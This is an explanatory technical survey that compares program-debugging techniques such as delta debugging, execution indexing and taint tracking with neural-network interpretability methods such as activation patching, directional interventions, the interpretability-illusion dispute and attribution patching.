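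Heimersheim and Nanda add that the results are very sensitive to the amount of noise. If the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model may still give the right answer, so there is nothing to restore. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a mathematical account of causal models, suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to allow only interventions that set values the model itself produces. With word replacement, each patched activation is such a value, though the resulting mixture of activations may not be one the model would produce.

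Even when researchers replace words, they have to choose which ones. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" to random names, they found all three with almost every method. The first change keeps the same names available for copying and alters only the choice between them, while the second changes the names themselves, so patching highlights the heads that copy them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions.

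The metric also affects the result. Some researchers measure the probability of the right answer, but equal changes in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability to 88 per cent if it started at 50 per cent, but to 1.5 per cent if it started at 0.2 per cent. A component that always adds the same amount to the logit would therefore look important in one run and irrelevant in another.

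Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The negative name mover head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and the head was clearly visible with that metric.

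Both papers recommend the logit difference in most cases. It ignores components that raise the logits of all names equally and so do not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can also be misleading. Suppose a patch in the Paris and Rome example damages the model so badly that both logits become 0. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, and the score is (0 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4, although the model has recovered no information about the Eiffel Tower. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

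Accuracy is a poor metric for a sweep because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. If ten heads contribute equally, all the credit may go to the one that happens to push the right answer into first place. Accuracy can still suit a final test of whether a set of components is enough to perform the task.

### Sweeps and subset searches

HOWCOME's tests on GCC were slow, so delta debugging was a sensible choice because it is designed to find a cause with few tests. However, each result determines which test to run next, so the search is largely sequential.

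A researcher who patches a network can choose all the tests in advance. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 patched runs. If each batch contains 100 copies of the prompt, and hooks replace a different activation in each copy, the sweep takes 21 batches. The runs do not change the model's parameters, write files or send messages, so the researcher has nothing to reset between them.

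Sweeps take many runs when they cover small units or many prompts. Zhang and Nanda tested whole heads at all positions together, but averaged over 500 prompts, which takes 72,000 patched runs for each method of corruption. Testing every MLP neuron at every position would take 516,096 runs for one pair of 14-token prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the residual stream, and moving to smaller ones where the effects are large. Attribution patching makes finer sweeps practical by estimating the results from gradients.

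Most sweeps test one site at a time, so they can miss components that matter only in combination. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still find the indirect object when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but not when they removed all the later MLPs together. A researcher who saw only the individual results would have concluded that eleven of the twelve MLPs were unimportant. Heads that take over when others fail cause a similar problem.

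Zhang and Nanda found a related result when they restored several neighbouring MLPs together, as Meng and colleagues had done. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the largest effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. The joint patch therefore measures the effect of the group but gives little evidence about which layer in it matters.

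Vig and colleagues reported a much larger gap in GPT-2 small, where the indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0 but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons strengthen one another's effects. However, much of the gap could come from their metric, which measures changes in the ratio between two probabilities, because such changes multiply. An effect of 112.3 means that the ratio became about 113 times as large, and the natural logarithm of 113 is about 4.7. If effects were measured by logit difference, which is the logarithm of this ratio, the neurons' separate effects would add up to nearly the joint effect. This comparison is approximate because the figures are averages over many prompts, but it is a reason not to treat the gap as proof that the neurons interact. For attention heads on a different set of prompts, the sum and the joint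 effect differed by at most 11.3 per cent.

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, subsets, which is too many to test. Vig and colleagues used a greedy search, which starts with the head that has the largest effect and then repeatedly adds the head that increases the effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. Selecting ten heads this way takes roughly 1,400 tests on each prompt, but the search can miss a pair of heads that work only together, because neither increases the effect when added alone.

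Delta debugging handles such pairs better because it starts with all the differences and removes some of them. Suppose a program crashes only if two values are both present, and the search puts them in different halves. Neither half causes the crash alone. The search then keeps one half in the passing run while it looks for the missing value in the other, so the partner is already present when it finds that value. But delta debugging needs a clear boundary between passing and failing, whereas a patching score changes gradually. Researchers could choose a threshold, but the result might then depend on which one they chose.

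Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26 heads were a complete explanation. If they were, removing any group of them from the full model should have the same effect as removing that group from the 26 alone. Random groups and whole classes of heads passed this test. A greedy search for the worst case found groups whose removal left the logit differences of the full model and the 26 heads up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Most of these groups mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

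A sweep can also miss information that is spread over many neurons. Patching a whole residual stream vector would transfer this information along with everything else in the vector, while patching one neuron would transfer too little of it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a form of interchange intervention that replaces only the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions:

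new vector = corrupted + *P*(clean − corrupted)

Here *P* is a matrix that keeps the chosen directions and removes the rest. If *P* keeps a single coordinate, this patches one neuron, and if it keeps them all, it patches the whole vector. Researchers usually do not know the right directions in advance, so they use optimisation to learn directions that make the network's answers match those of a proposed algorithm. They measure the match as the proportion of interventions for which the two agree. The method can therefore find variables that a sweep over neurons would miss, but only after somebody has proposed an algorithm.

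## Matching two runs and mixing their states

Before copying a value from one run into another, an observer has to decide where in the second run it belongs. This is usually easy in a transformer but often hard in a program. State replacement and activation patching create a mixed run, whose state comes partly from each original run. A mixed run can behave in ways that neither original did, and an observer may mistake this for the system's normal behaviour.

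### Matching points in two program runs

A program can execute the same line thousands of times, and two runs may do so different numbers of times. Xin, Sumner and Zhang (2008), in *Efficient Program Execution Indexing*, give an example like this one:

```
while more_records():
    get_input()        # call A
get_input()            # call B
```

A program reads input at call A inside a loop and at call B after it. In the original run, the loop runs twice, so the log records two inputs from A and then one from B. A programmer then replays the run from the log but makes the loop condition false from the start, so the program reads only once, at B. The replay tool should supply the third recorded input, but if it matches reads by counting them, it supplies the first. Matching by call stack separates A from B, but not the two reads at A, which have identical call stacks.

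Xin and colleagues identify each moment in a run by an "execution index", which lists the function calls, branches and loop iterations that enclose it. The original run's reads have the indices "loop, A, read", "loop, loop, A, read" and "B, read". The single read in the altered run also has the index "B, read", so it matches the third of these. To define the index for any program, they use the program's code to derive a grammar that describes every possible run. Parsing a run with this grammar produces a tree, and an index is a path through that tree.

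Tracking the index made programs 42 per cent slower on average. Sumner and Zhang later reduced the average overhead to 25 per cent with a different technique (*Identifying Execution Points For Dynamic Analyses*, 2013).

Moments with the same index aren't always the ones a programmer wants to compare. If one run processes an extra record at the beginning, its third iteration may correspond to the other run's second. Xin and colleagues therefore let programmers add values from the program's state, such as a record's identifier, to the index.

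Memory also has to be matched, which Zeller did with memory graphs. *Memory Indexing* (Sumner and Zhang, 2010) instead gives each memory location an index that is the same in both runs, and translates pointers into these indices before copying them.

### Matching two forward passes

A standard transformer runs the same layers on every forward pass, so each head or MLP in one run has a counterpart in any other. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, their positions match as well, which is why researchers usually replace words with others of the same token length.

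If one landmark's name takes two tokens and another's takes four, the words after the name are at different positions in the two prompts. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025) match such prompts with a schema, which divides each prompt into spans of tokens that have similar meanings across the dataset. They use it to find circuits, the smallest parts of a network's computation that can perform a task. Earlier methods treated a component as equally relevant at every position. Letting its relevance vary gave a better trade-off between a circuit's size and how faithfully it reproduced the model's behaviour.

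A schema serves a similar purpose to an execution index, but it depends on a judgement about what the words mean, whereas a tool can derive the index from the program's code. A schema also leaves open how to match spans of different lengths, such as two tokens and four, which can't be paired one to one. Activations carry information about position too, so even a well-matched patch may transfer the wrong position information.

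In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send a token to expert 3 in the clean run and expert 7 in the corrupted run, so the activations inside expert 3 have no counterpart in the corrupted run. A researcher can patch the experts' combined output, which exists in both runs, but this doesn't show what happened inside each expert. A patch to an earlier layer can also change the router's choice, much as changing a variable can make a program take a different branch.

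Matching is hardest when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two sampled responses to one question might take 300 and 900 tokens and go through different steps, so the 200th token of one has no obvious counterpart in the other. A researcher could patch only at places recognisable in both, such as the last token before the answer, or could give both runs the same reasoning text and change one detail of the question. With the second method, the positions match if the two questions have the same number of tokens, but the experiment no longer tests how the model would have reasoned by itself.

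### How copying one variable can mislead

In *Comparative Causality* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013), William Sumner and Xiangyu Zhang, one of the developers of predicate switching, examined what can go wrong after a tool has matched two runs correctly. This is their main example, without one unused variable:

```
y = input()
z = input()
if y > 1 and z < 6:
    y = 5
else:
    y = y + 1
print(y)
```

Suppose the passing run prints 2 and the failing run prints 3. To find the cause, delta debugging copies values from the failing run into the passing run just before the "if" statement:

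| Run | y | z | Branch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 | 3 | else | 2 |
| Failing | 2 | 6 | else | 3 |
| Passing, with *y* copied | 2 | 3 | if | 5 |
| Passing, with *y* and *z* copied | 2 | 6 | else | 3 |

Copying *y* alone makes the program take a branch that neither original run took and print 5. The search therefore treats *y* as insufficient and reports both variables as the cause. Sumner and Zhang argue that the search should report only *y*. The program uses *z* only in the condition, which was false in both runs, so *z* did not cause the program to produce 3 instead of 2.

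Sumner and Zhang's judgement depends on what they want to explain. In the failing run, changing *z* from 6 to 3 would change the output from 3 to 5, so *z* can affect the output. But they want to explain why these two runs differ, and the result of 5 distracts from that.

They call this problem confounding by partial state replacement. A test is confounded if the mixed run reaches a point that neither original run reached, or if it uses a data dependence that neither used. (A data dependence is a link between an instruction that writes a value and a later one that reads it.) The second kind can occur without a new branch:

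```
x = [0, 1, 2, 3]
x[z] = 5
print(x[y])
```

The first run starts with *y* = 1 and *z* = 2 and prints 1. The second starts with *y* = 2 and *z* = 3 and prints 2. Copying only *y* from the second run into the first gives *y* = 2 and *z* = 2, so the last line reads the 5 that the program has just written, which neither original run does.

Delta debugging can also miss causes when a failure happens because the program did not execute something. In this example, the correct run starts with *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, and the faulty run starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 6:

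```
if x > y:
    x = 3
print(x)
```

The correct run prints 3 and the faulty one prints 1. Copying *x* = 1 into the correct run makes it print 1, so *x* seems to be the whole cause. But copying *x* = 5 into the faulty run makes it print 5, because *y* is still too large for the program to execute the second line. The tool must also copy *y* to make the faulty run print 3. Sumner and Zhang therefore require a set of causes to work in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise comparing noising with denoising for a similar reason.

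### Fifteen bugs and a way to hold branches fixed

Sumner and Zhang tested their method on 15 real bugs in find, gnuplot, grep, make and tar. For grep, make and tar, they used all the bugs from a one-year period that they could reproduce and that occurred consistently. They compared their method with a version of delta debugging that already included better run matching.

New branches in mixed runs caused errors in delta debugging's explanations for 11 of the 15 bugs, and omitted instructions caused errors for five. Delta debugging missed at least one cause for 12 of the bugs. New data dependences also occurred but affected the results only by changing which branches the program took.

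In one of these bugs, tar's backup option caused it to extract files and then replace them with the old ones, so it appeared to have extracted nothing. This happened because tar failed to create a directory that already existed and treated the failure as an error. To reproduce the error, delta debugging copied the failed result of the directory command into the successful run. But tar also checks a separate variable for the reason the command failed, and this variable still had its value from the successful run. As a result, tar treated the failure as an unrecoverable error and stopped, so the search could not continue.

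To avoid this, Sumner and Zhang first restrict the search to differences that could have led to the different output, following dependences backwards through both runs. They then control the mixed run with a record of the branches in the originals:

- If both runs took the same branch at some point, the mixed run must take it too.
- If they took different branches, the mixed run evaluates the condition normally.
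- If only one run reached the point, the mixed run follows that run's choice.

In the example with *y* and *z*, both runs took the "else" branch, so the mixed run must add 1 to the copied *y*, and it prints 3. The tool correctly reports *y* alone. These rules do not prevent new data dependences, so the list example would still print 5. Sumner and Zhang also designed a stricter method that prevents both kinds of confounding, but it has to check every instruction and would be far too slow.

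With branches held fixed, they found the root cause of 11 of the 15 bugs, compared with four for delta debugging. For the remaining four bugs, their method explained why the two runs differed, but the runs were too different for this to explain the bug. They had no correct run for ten of the 15 bugs, so they created one for each by predicate switching.

Their method took just over 2.5 minutes per bug on average, compared with 13.8 minutes for delta debugging. But one grep bug took delta debugging about two hours and 18 minutes, two-thirds of its total time. Without that bug, the averages would be about 2.7 and 4.9 minutes. Sumner and Zhang report that their explanations contained every relevant instruction and no irrelevant ones. They judged this by hand against an ideal explanation, which they defined by the same properties their method aims for, so the number of root causes is stronger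 evidence.

### Freezing activations

Path patching resembles this remedy because every head except the sender keeps its original value. In both methods, the rest of the computation cannot respond to the change in an unfamiliar way. But Sumner and Zhang fix only which branches the program takes and let it calculate new values, as it does when it prints 3. Freezing a head fixes its output, which also prevents its normal response to the patch.

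A closer counterpart would fix the attention weights and let each head compute a new output from them. The heads would then read from the same tokens as before, but could pass on different information. However, Sumner and Zhang's rules apply where the two original runs agree, and attention weights are continuous and rarely agree exactly, so a researcher would have to decide how close two weights must be to count as agreeing. The choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model is discrete and would fit the rules better.

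Freezing also mixes states from the two runs. If one head has a new output and the others keep their old ones, their sum in the residual stream may be a vector that occurred in neither original run.

### When part of a vector activates an unused pathway

Activation patching has no equivalent of Zeller's unresolved tests to reveal a bad mixture, so researchers have to look for other signs of confounding. Sumner and Zhang's definition does not transfer directly, because every forward pass uses the same layers and connections. The nearest equivalent to a new branch is a neuron or pathway that has an influence in the mixed run but not in either original run.

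Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation vector. For a single direction *v* of length one, the formula for patching along chosen directions becomes:

new vector = old + (*v* · source − *v* · old) *v*

In a simplified version of their example, a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 if John's does, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in both cases, although later layers would respond if it changed. Patching the whole vector from a sentence with Mary first, (1, 0), into the run on a sentence with John first, (−1, 0), doesn't change the answer.

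Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors' components in this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × *v* = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now active, and later layers respond to it. The diagonal seems both to carry the order of the names and to control the answer, but the first neuron carries the order and the second controls the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction "causally disconnected" and the second's "dormant". As with *y* and *z*, copying only part of the state produces behaviour that neither run had, although copying all of it gives an ordinary result.

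MLPs can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, a matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task about Mary and John. They used optimisation to learn a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when they patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They tried this in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from zero), which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and in the residual stream after that layer:

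| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, although patching the whole MLP did not. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a pathway rather than revealing an existing one. They consider the direction in the residual stream genuine, and support this with further experiments on the model's mechanism.

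Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in factual recall. Meng and colleagues had edited facts in GPT models by making a small change to one MLP's weights, and Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in that MLP, because the edit can work through a dormant pathway.

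### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to learn directions.

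They demonstrate this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues introduced. For an input *x*, its three neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals *x*. Both sides regard the third neuron as the obvious pathway. If the input is 1 and a researcher patches in this neuron's value from a run with input 5, the output changes to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that without the disconnected part of this direction, the output changes only to 1.8, so by that test even the obvious pathway would be an illusion.

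However, the 1.8 depends on the length of the direction. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. Rescaling it to (0, 2, 1)/√5 makes the output 5, so the obvious pathway passes the test. Makelov and colleagues do rescale their directions. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. The example does not support Makelov and colleagues' test either, because the output depends on only one direction and the supposedly illusory direction also passes.

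The larger disagreement is about whether a network has one correct description. Wu and colleagues compare the small network to the formula *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies *x* in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this case, since rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction the genuine one, but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to combine activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

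Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard finding a direction that changes only 4.2 per cent of answers as finding nothing. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage when very little has changed. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent. But the average logit difference in this task is about 3.5, so halving it is a considerable change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three components with effects of this size could together reverse it.

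The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only replace one answer with another, and would probably not work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got similar results, with 70 per cent of answers changing for the residual stream and 4 per cent for the MLP. So both sides agree that this MLP carries little of the information about the names' order. A researcher who also patches the whole MLP, or counts the answers that change, would probably not be misled. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which has the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

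As in the example with *y* and *z*, the right interpretation depends on the question. A dormant pathway is a real property of the network and may interest a researcher who wants to know how the network could behave, but it does not explain how the network produced its answer in an ordinary run.

### Measuring how far patched activations stray

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that partial patches can easily produce unnatural vectors. Suppose the natural vectors for some category fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and a researcher copies the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every pair of vectors.

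They then measured three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along learned directions. They compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set must move to form the other. All three methods produced a larger distance than the one between comparable sets of natural activations. They did not measure ordinary patching of whole heads or MLPs, which at least inserts a vector that the component produced in a real run.

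An unnatural vector produces the same output as a natural one if the two differ only in directions that later layers don't use. Grant and colleagues call such differences harmless for most claims about behaviour, and call a difference "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway.

They illustrate this with a small network that sorts vectors of four numbers into categories A and B. One of its neurons computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative:

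| Vector | Result | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is the first B vector plus the average difference between A and B. The network now classifies it as A, but this apparent success comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive for every natural vector.

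A patch can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a context input to their example. At low values of this input, the altered vector still gives A, but at somewhat higher values it gives a third category, C, which a natural vector would not give at those same values.

### Keeping patches close to natural activations

In the first example, moving the altered vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors removes the false effect. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking whether a patch activates neurons that are silent in natural runs. This would be close to Sumner and Zhang's check for new branches. Many language models use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers would need to set a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent.

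Their main remedy applies when researchers learn the direction by optimisation. Suppose a patch should make the model treat Mary's name as first and John's as repeated. They average the activations from real sentences with these properties and, during optimisation, penalise patched vectors that are far from this average. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched vectors closer to natural activations without making the patches less accurate.

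In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained directions with this penalty alone. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99 per cent. The directions also worked better on categories outside the training data, where differences in distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. They acknowledge that staying closer to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

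*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score responses during training, flags unusual patches automatically. It records the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of a component's natural activations, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation *a*:

*D* = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

This formula measures distance relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. The library flags a patch if *D* is above 2. That threshold would suit a single number, but distances grow with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed vectors of 768 numbers, *D* is typically about √768, or 28, so applying the formula and threshold to whole vectors would flag nearly every natural activation too.

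*reward-lens* then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs, and harmless otherwise. It cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a considerable fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but they constructed their pernicious cases and did not estimate how common such cases are. Their example with the additional input shows why a small effect is poor evidence that a patch is harmless. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations stray and repeating each patch in different contexts, although nobody can test every context.

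## Following influence with taint tracking and gradients

State replacement and activation patching need a new run for each change tested, but binary analysts and interpretability researchers also have methods that examine many values in a single run. Taint tracking marks everything a program computes from a chosen input. In a neural network, gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each activation, and attribution patching uses them to estimate the results of thousands of patches.

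### Adding analysis code to a running program

Breakpoints and detours intercept a program at a few chosen places, but an analyst who wants to follow a piece of data has to watch nearly every instruction. Dynamic binary instrumentation makes this practical by running a modified copy of the program's code. Luk, Cohn and colleagues (2005), in *Pin*, describe how Intel's tool of that name works:

1. Pin takes control of the program through ptrace, as a debugger does, and loads itself into the program's memory.
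2. It copies the next instructions, usually up to a call, a return or an unconditional jump.
3. For each instruction it copies, it runs code written by the analyst, which can insert a call to an analysis function.
4. It saves the copy in a "code cache" and runs it. The copy ends with a jump back to Pin.
5. Pin finds the next piece of code in the cache, or copies it if the program has not reached it before.

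The processor runs Pin's copy of the code, never the original. Pin copies a loop only once, even if the program repeats it a million times, and can link one copy directly to the next so that execution doesn't return to Pin each time. The inserted functions can read registers and memory and, to a limited extent, overwrite them. Pin keeps the addresses and values that the program reads the same as in an ordinary run. It cannot instrument the operating system code that the program calls.

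DynamoRIO and Valgrind also run code from a cache. Luk and colleagues counted how often programs executed each basic block, a stretch of code without jumps into or out of the middle. Pin did the counting 3.3 times as fast as Valgrind and twice as fast as DynamoRIO, partly because it optimises the inserted code automatically.

According to Valgrind's manual, programs run about four times slower under a tool that adds no analysis. Memcheck, which checks every memory access and every computed value to find memory errors, makes programs 10 to 50 times slower. Nethercote and Seward (2007), in *Valgrind*, emphasise the framework's support for "shadow values", which let a tool store a description of the value in every register and memory location, much as Purify does for memory.

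### Labels that follow the data

Taint tracking uses shadow values to record where data came from. The analyst labels some inputs, such as the bytes of a file. Whenever an instruction computes a value from labelled data, the tool gives the result the same labels. The analyst then reads the labels on a value of interest, such as the size of a memory allocation, to see which input bytes could have affected it.

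The rule is simple, but it can report influence where there is none and miss influence that exists. Both mistakes occur in this program, where *x* is a labelled input byte:

```
a = (2 * x) & 1
b = 0
if x > 100: b = 1
```

The operation "& 1" keeps only the last binary digit. Since 2*x* is always even, *a* is always 0, but a simple taint tracker labels it because the program computed it from *x*, a false positive called over-tainting. *b* depends entirely on *x*, but it has no label because the program only copies the constants 0 and 1 into it.

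A tool could label every value that the program assigns inside a branch that depends on *x*. This would work when *x* is 150, but when *x* is 50, the program skips the assignment, so the tool has no instruction to label, even though *b* is 0 because of *x*. This approach also increases over-tainting. If a program checks the first byte of a file before doing anything else, nearly all its later values would receive that byte's label.

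Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, measured how often taint tracking is right. They changed each byte of some small files in ten ways and recorded which branch conditions received different values. They compared these results with the labels from DataFlowSanitizer, a taint tracker that a compiler inserts into programs. For djpeg, a program that decodes JPEG images, the labels included every real influence, but 78 per cent of the influences they indicated were false. The researchers compared only runs that followed the same path, so this test did not count missed control dependence as an error.

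They also measured libdft, a taint tracker built on Pin, on six programs, which ran between 2.4 and 25 times slower with libdft than with Pin alone. DataFlowSanitizer made programs at most three times slower, but it requires their source code.

Even a correct label does not show how large an influence is. If *y* = 8*a* + *b*/8, then *y* has labels from both *a* and *b*, although a change in *a* has 64 times as much effect as an equal change in *b*.

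### What a backward pass adds

Taint labels would reveal little about a transformer. The softmax in an attention head gives every earlier token some weight, so after the first layer the vector at the last position would have labels from every token in the prompt. Researchers need to know how much each activation matters, which a gradient measures.

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. For a chain of operations, the rates multiply. Suppose *u* = *a*² and *m* = 3*u*. At *a* = 2, *u* changes four times as fast as *a*, and *m* changes three times as fast as *u*, so the gradient of *m* with respect to *a* is 12.

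A backward pass applies this rule from the output towards the input. It starts with a single number, such as a logit difference, and calculates that number's gradient with respect to the activations of the last layer. It then works back to the start of the network, using each layer's gradients to calculate those of the layer before. One backward pass therefore gives the gradient for every activation. Deep learning libraries already implement this, because training uses gradients with respect to the parameters.

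Taint tracking works in the opposite direction, from chosen inputs to everything they affect. To find which of a thousand input bytes influenced one value, an analyst needs a distinct label or a separate run for each byte.

### Deriving attribution patching

Neel Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic with Chris Olah and others, to make patching practical in large models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats a patch as a small change to the corrupted run. Let *M*(*a*) be the logit difference when a researcher sets one activation to *a* in that run and lets later layers respond. The true effect of a patch is

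*M*(clean activation) − *M*(corrupted activation).

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, and the change in its value is approximately the change in its input multiplied by its slope. So the effect is approximately

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient at the corrupted run.

For vectors, the dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. In the example with Paris and Rome, suppose a component's output is (0.5, 1) in the corrupted run and (1.5, 0) in the clean run, and the gradient is (2, −1). The change is (1, −1), so the estimated effect is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. This would raise the logit difference from −2 to 1, for a score of 0.6.

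Patching each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 forward passes, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Attribution patching needs only those two runs and one backward pass, which takes about as long as two forward passes. Getting a separate estimate for every neuron at every position takes nearly the same amount of computation. Nanda calculates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position one by one in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, a 1,024-token prompt has about 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, which would be impractical to patch individually.

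Nanda proposes using the method to generate hypotheses. A researcher can then patch only the activations with the largest estimates. If an unimportant component has a high estimate, the researcher will discover the error by patching it, but they may never test an important component with a low estimate.

An attention layer's estimate is also exactly the sum of its heads' estimates, although real effects need not add up this way. Attribution patching therefore cannot detect heads that matter only in combination. Nanda found it a decent approximation for small parts of the computation, such as one head's output, but a bad one for whole residual stream vectors.

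### When the slope is misleading

A simple function shows how the estimate can miss an effect completely:

*m* = max(0, *a* − 1)

Suppose *a* is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching the clean value into the corrupted run raises *m* from 0 to 2, but the gradient at *a* = 0 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run changes *m* by −2, but the gradient at *a* = 3 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a change of −3.

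Attention heads often have nearly flat regions. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first has a score 8 points higher, which gives it 99.97 per cent of the weight. A patch to the head's query makes the second token's score 8 points higher instead, so the first token loses almost all its weight. Attribution patching uses the slope at the starting point, so it predicts a loss of about half a percentage point.

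Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that this problem hid many important queries and keys. They corrected it by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found important components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly but lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −1.0, an error of about a tenth, the estimated total is zero. To find such components, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer. Blocking the layer responsible for the −1.0 reveals the direct effect. They then average the absolute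 values of all the estimates.

AtP\* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find the most important components and confirm them with real patches. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including patching groups of components and then searching the most promising groups, and AtP\* did better still. Averaging over many prompts made the second correction less useful, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on others.

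This test measured how the methods ranked components, and Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimates were to the true effects. They also provide a way to check for components AtP\* has missed, by patching random groups of the remaining components and calculating a statistical limit on the largest effect any of them is likely to have.

### Averaging slopes and measuring curvature

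Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along the path between the two activations. In the example with *m*, the slope is 0 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 1 for the rest. The average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 gives the correct change of 2. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points in this example, each in the middle of its interval, the estimate is 2.1.

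Following a separate path for every component loses much of the speed of attribution patching. A variant called EAP-IG uses one path for the whole network and can score all the connections between components together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes how it moves the input in steps between the corrupted and clean prompts and averages the gradients from each step. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the averaging reduces the errors caused by a flat starting point. However, all the activations change along this path, whereas a real patch changes one component and lets only later layers respond, so the average may not equal the effect of the patch.

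*RelP* (2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output score among the activations in each earlier layer using rules that keep the total the same. *RelP* reports that its results agree more closely with activation patching than those from ordinary gradients.

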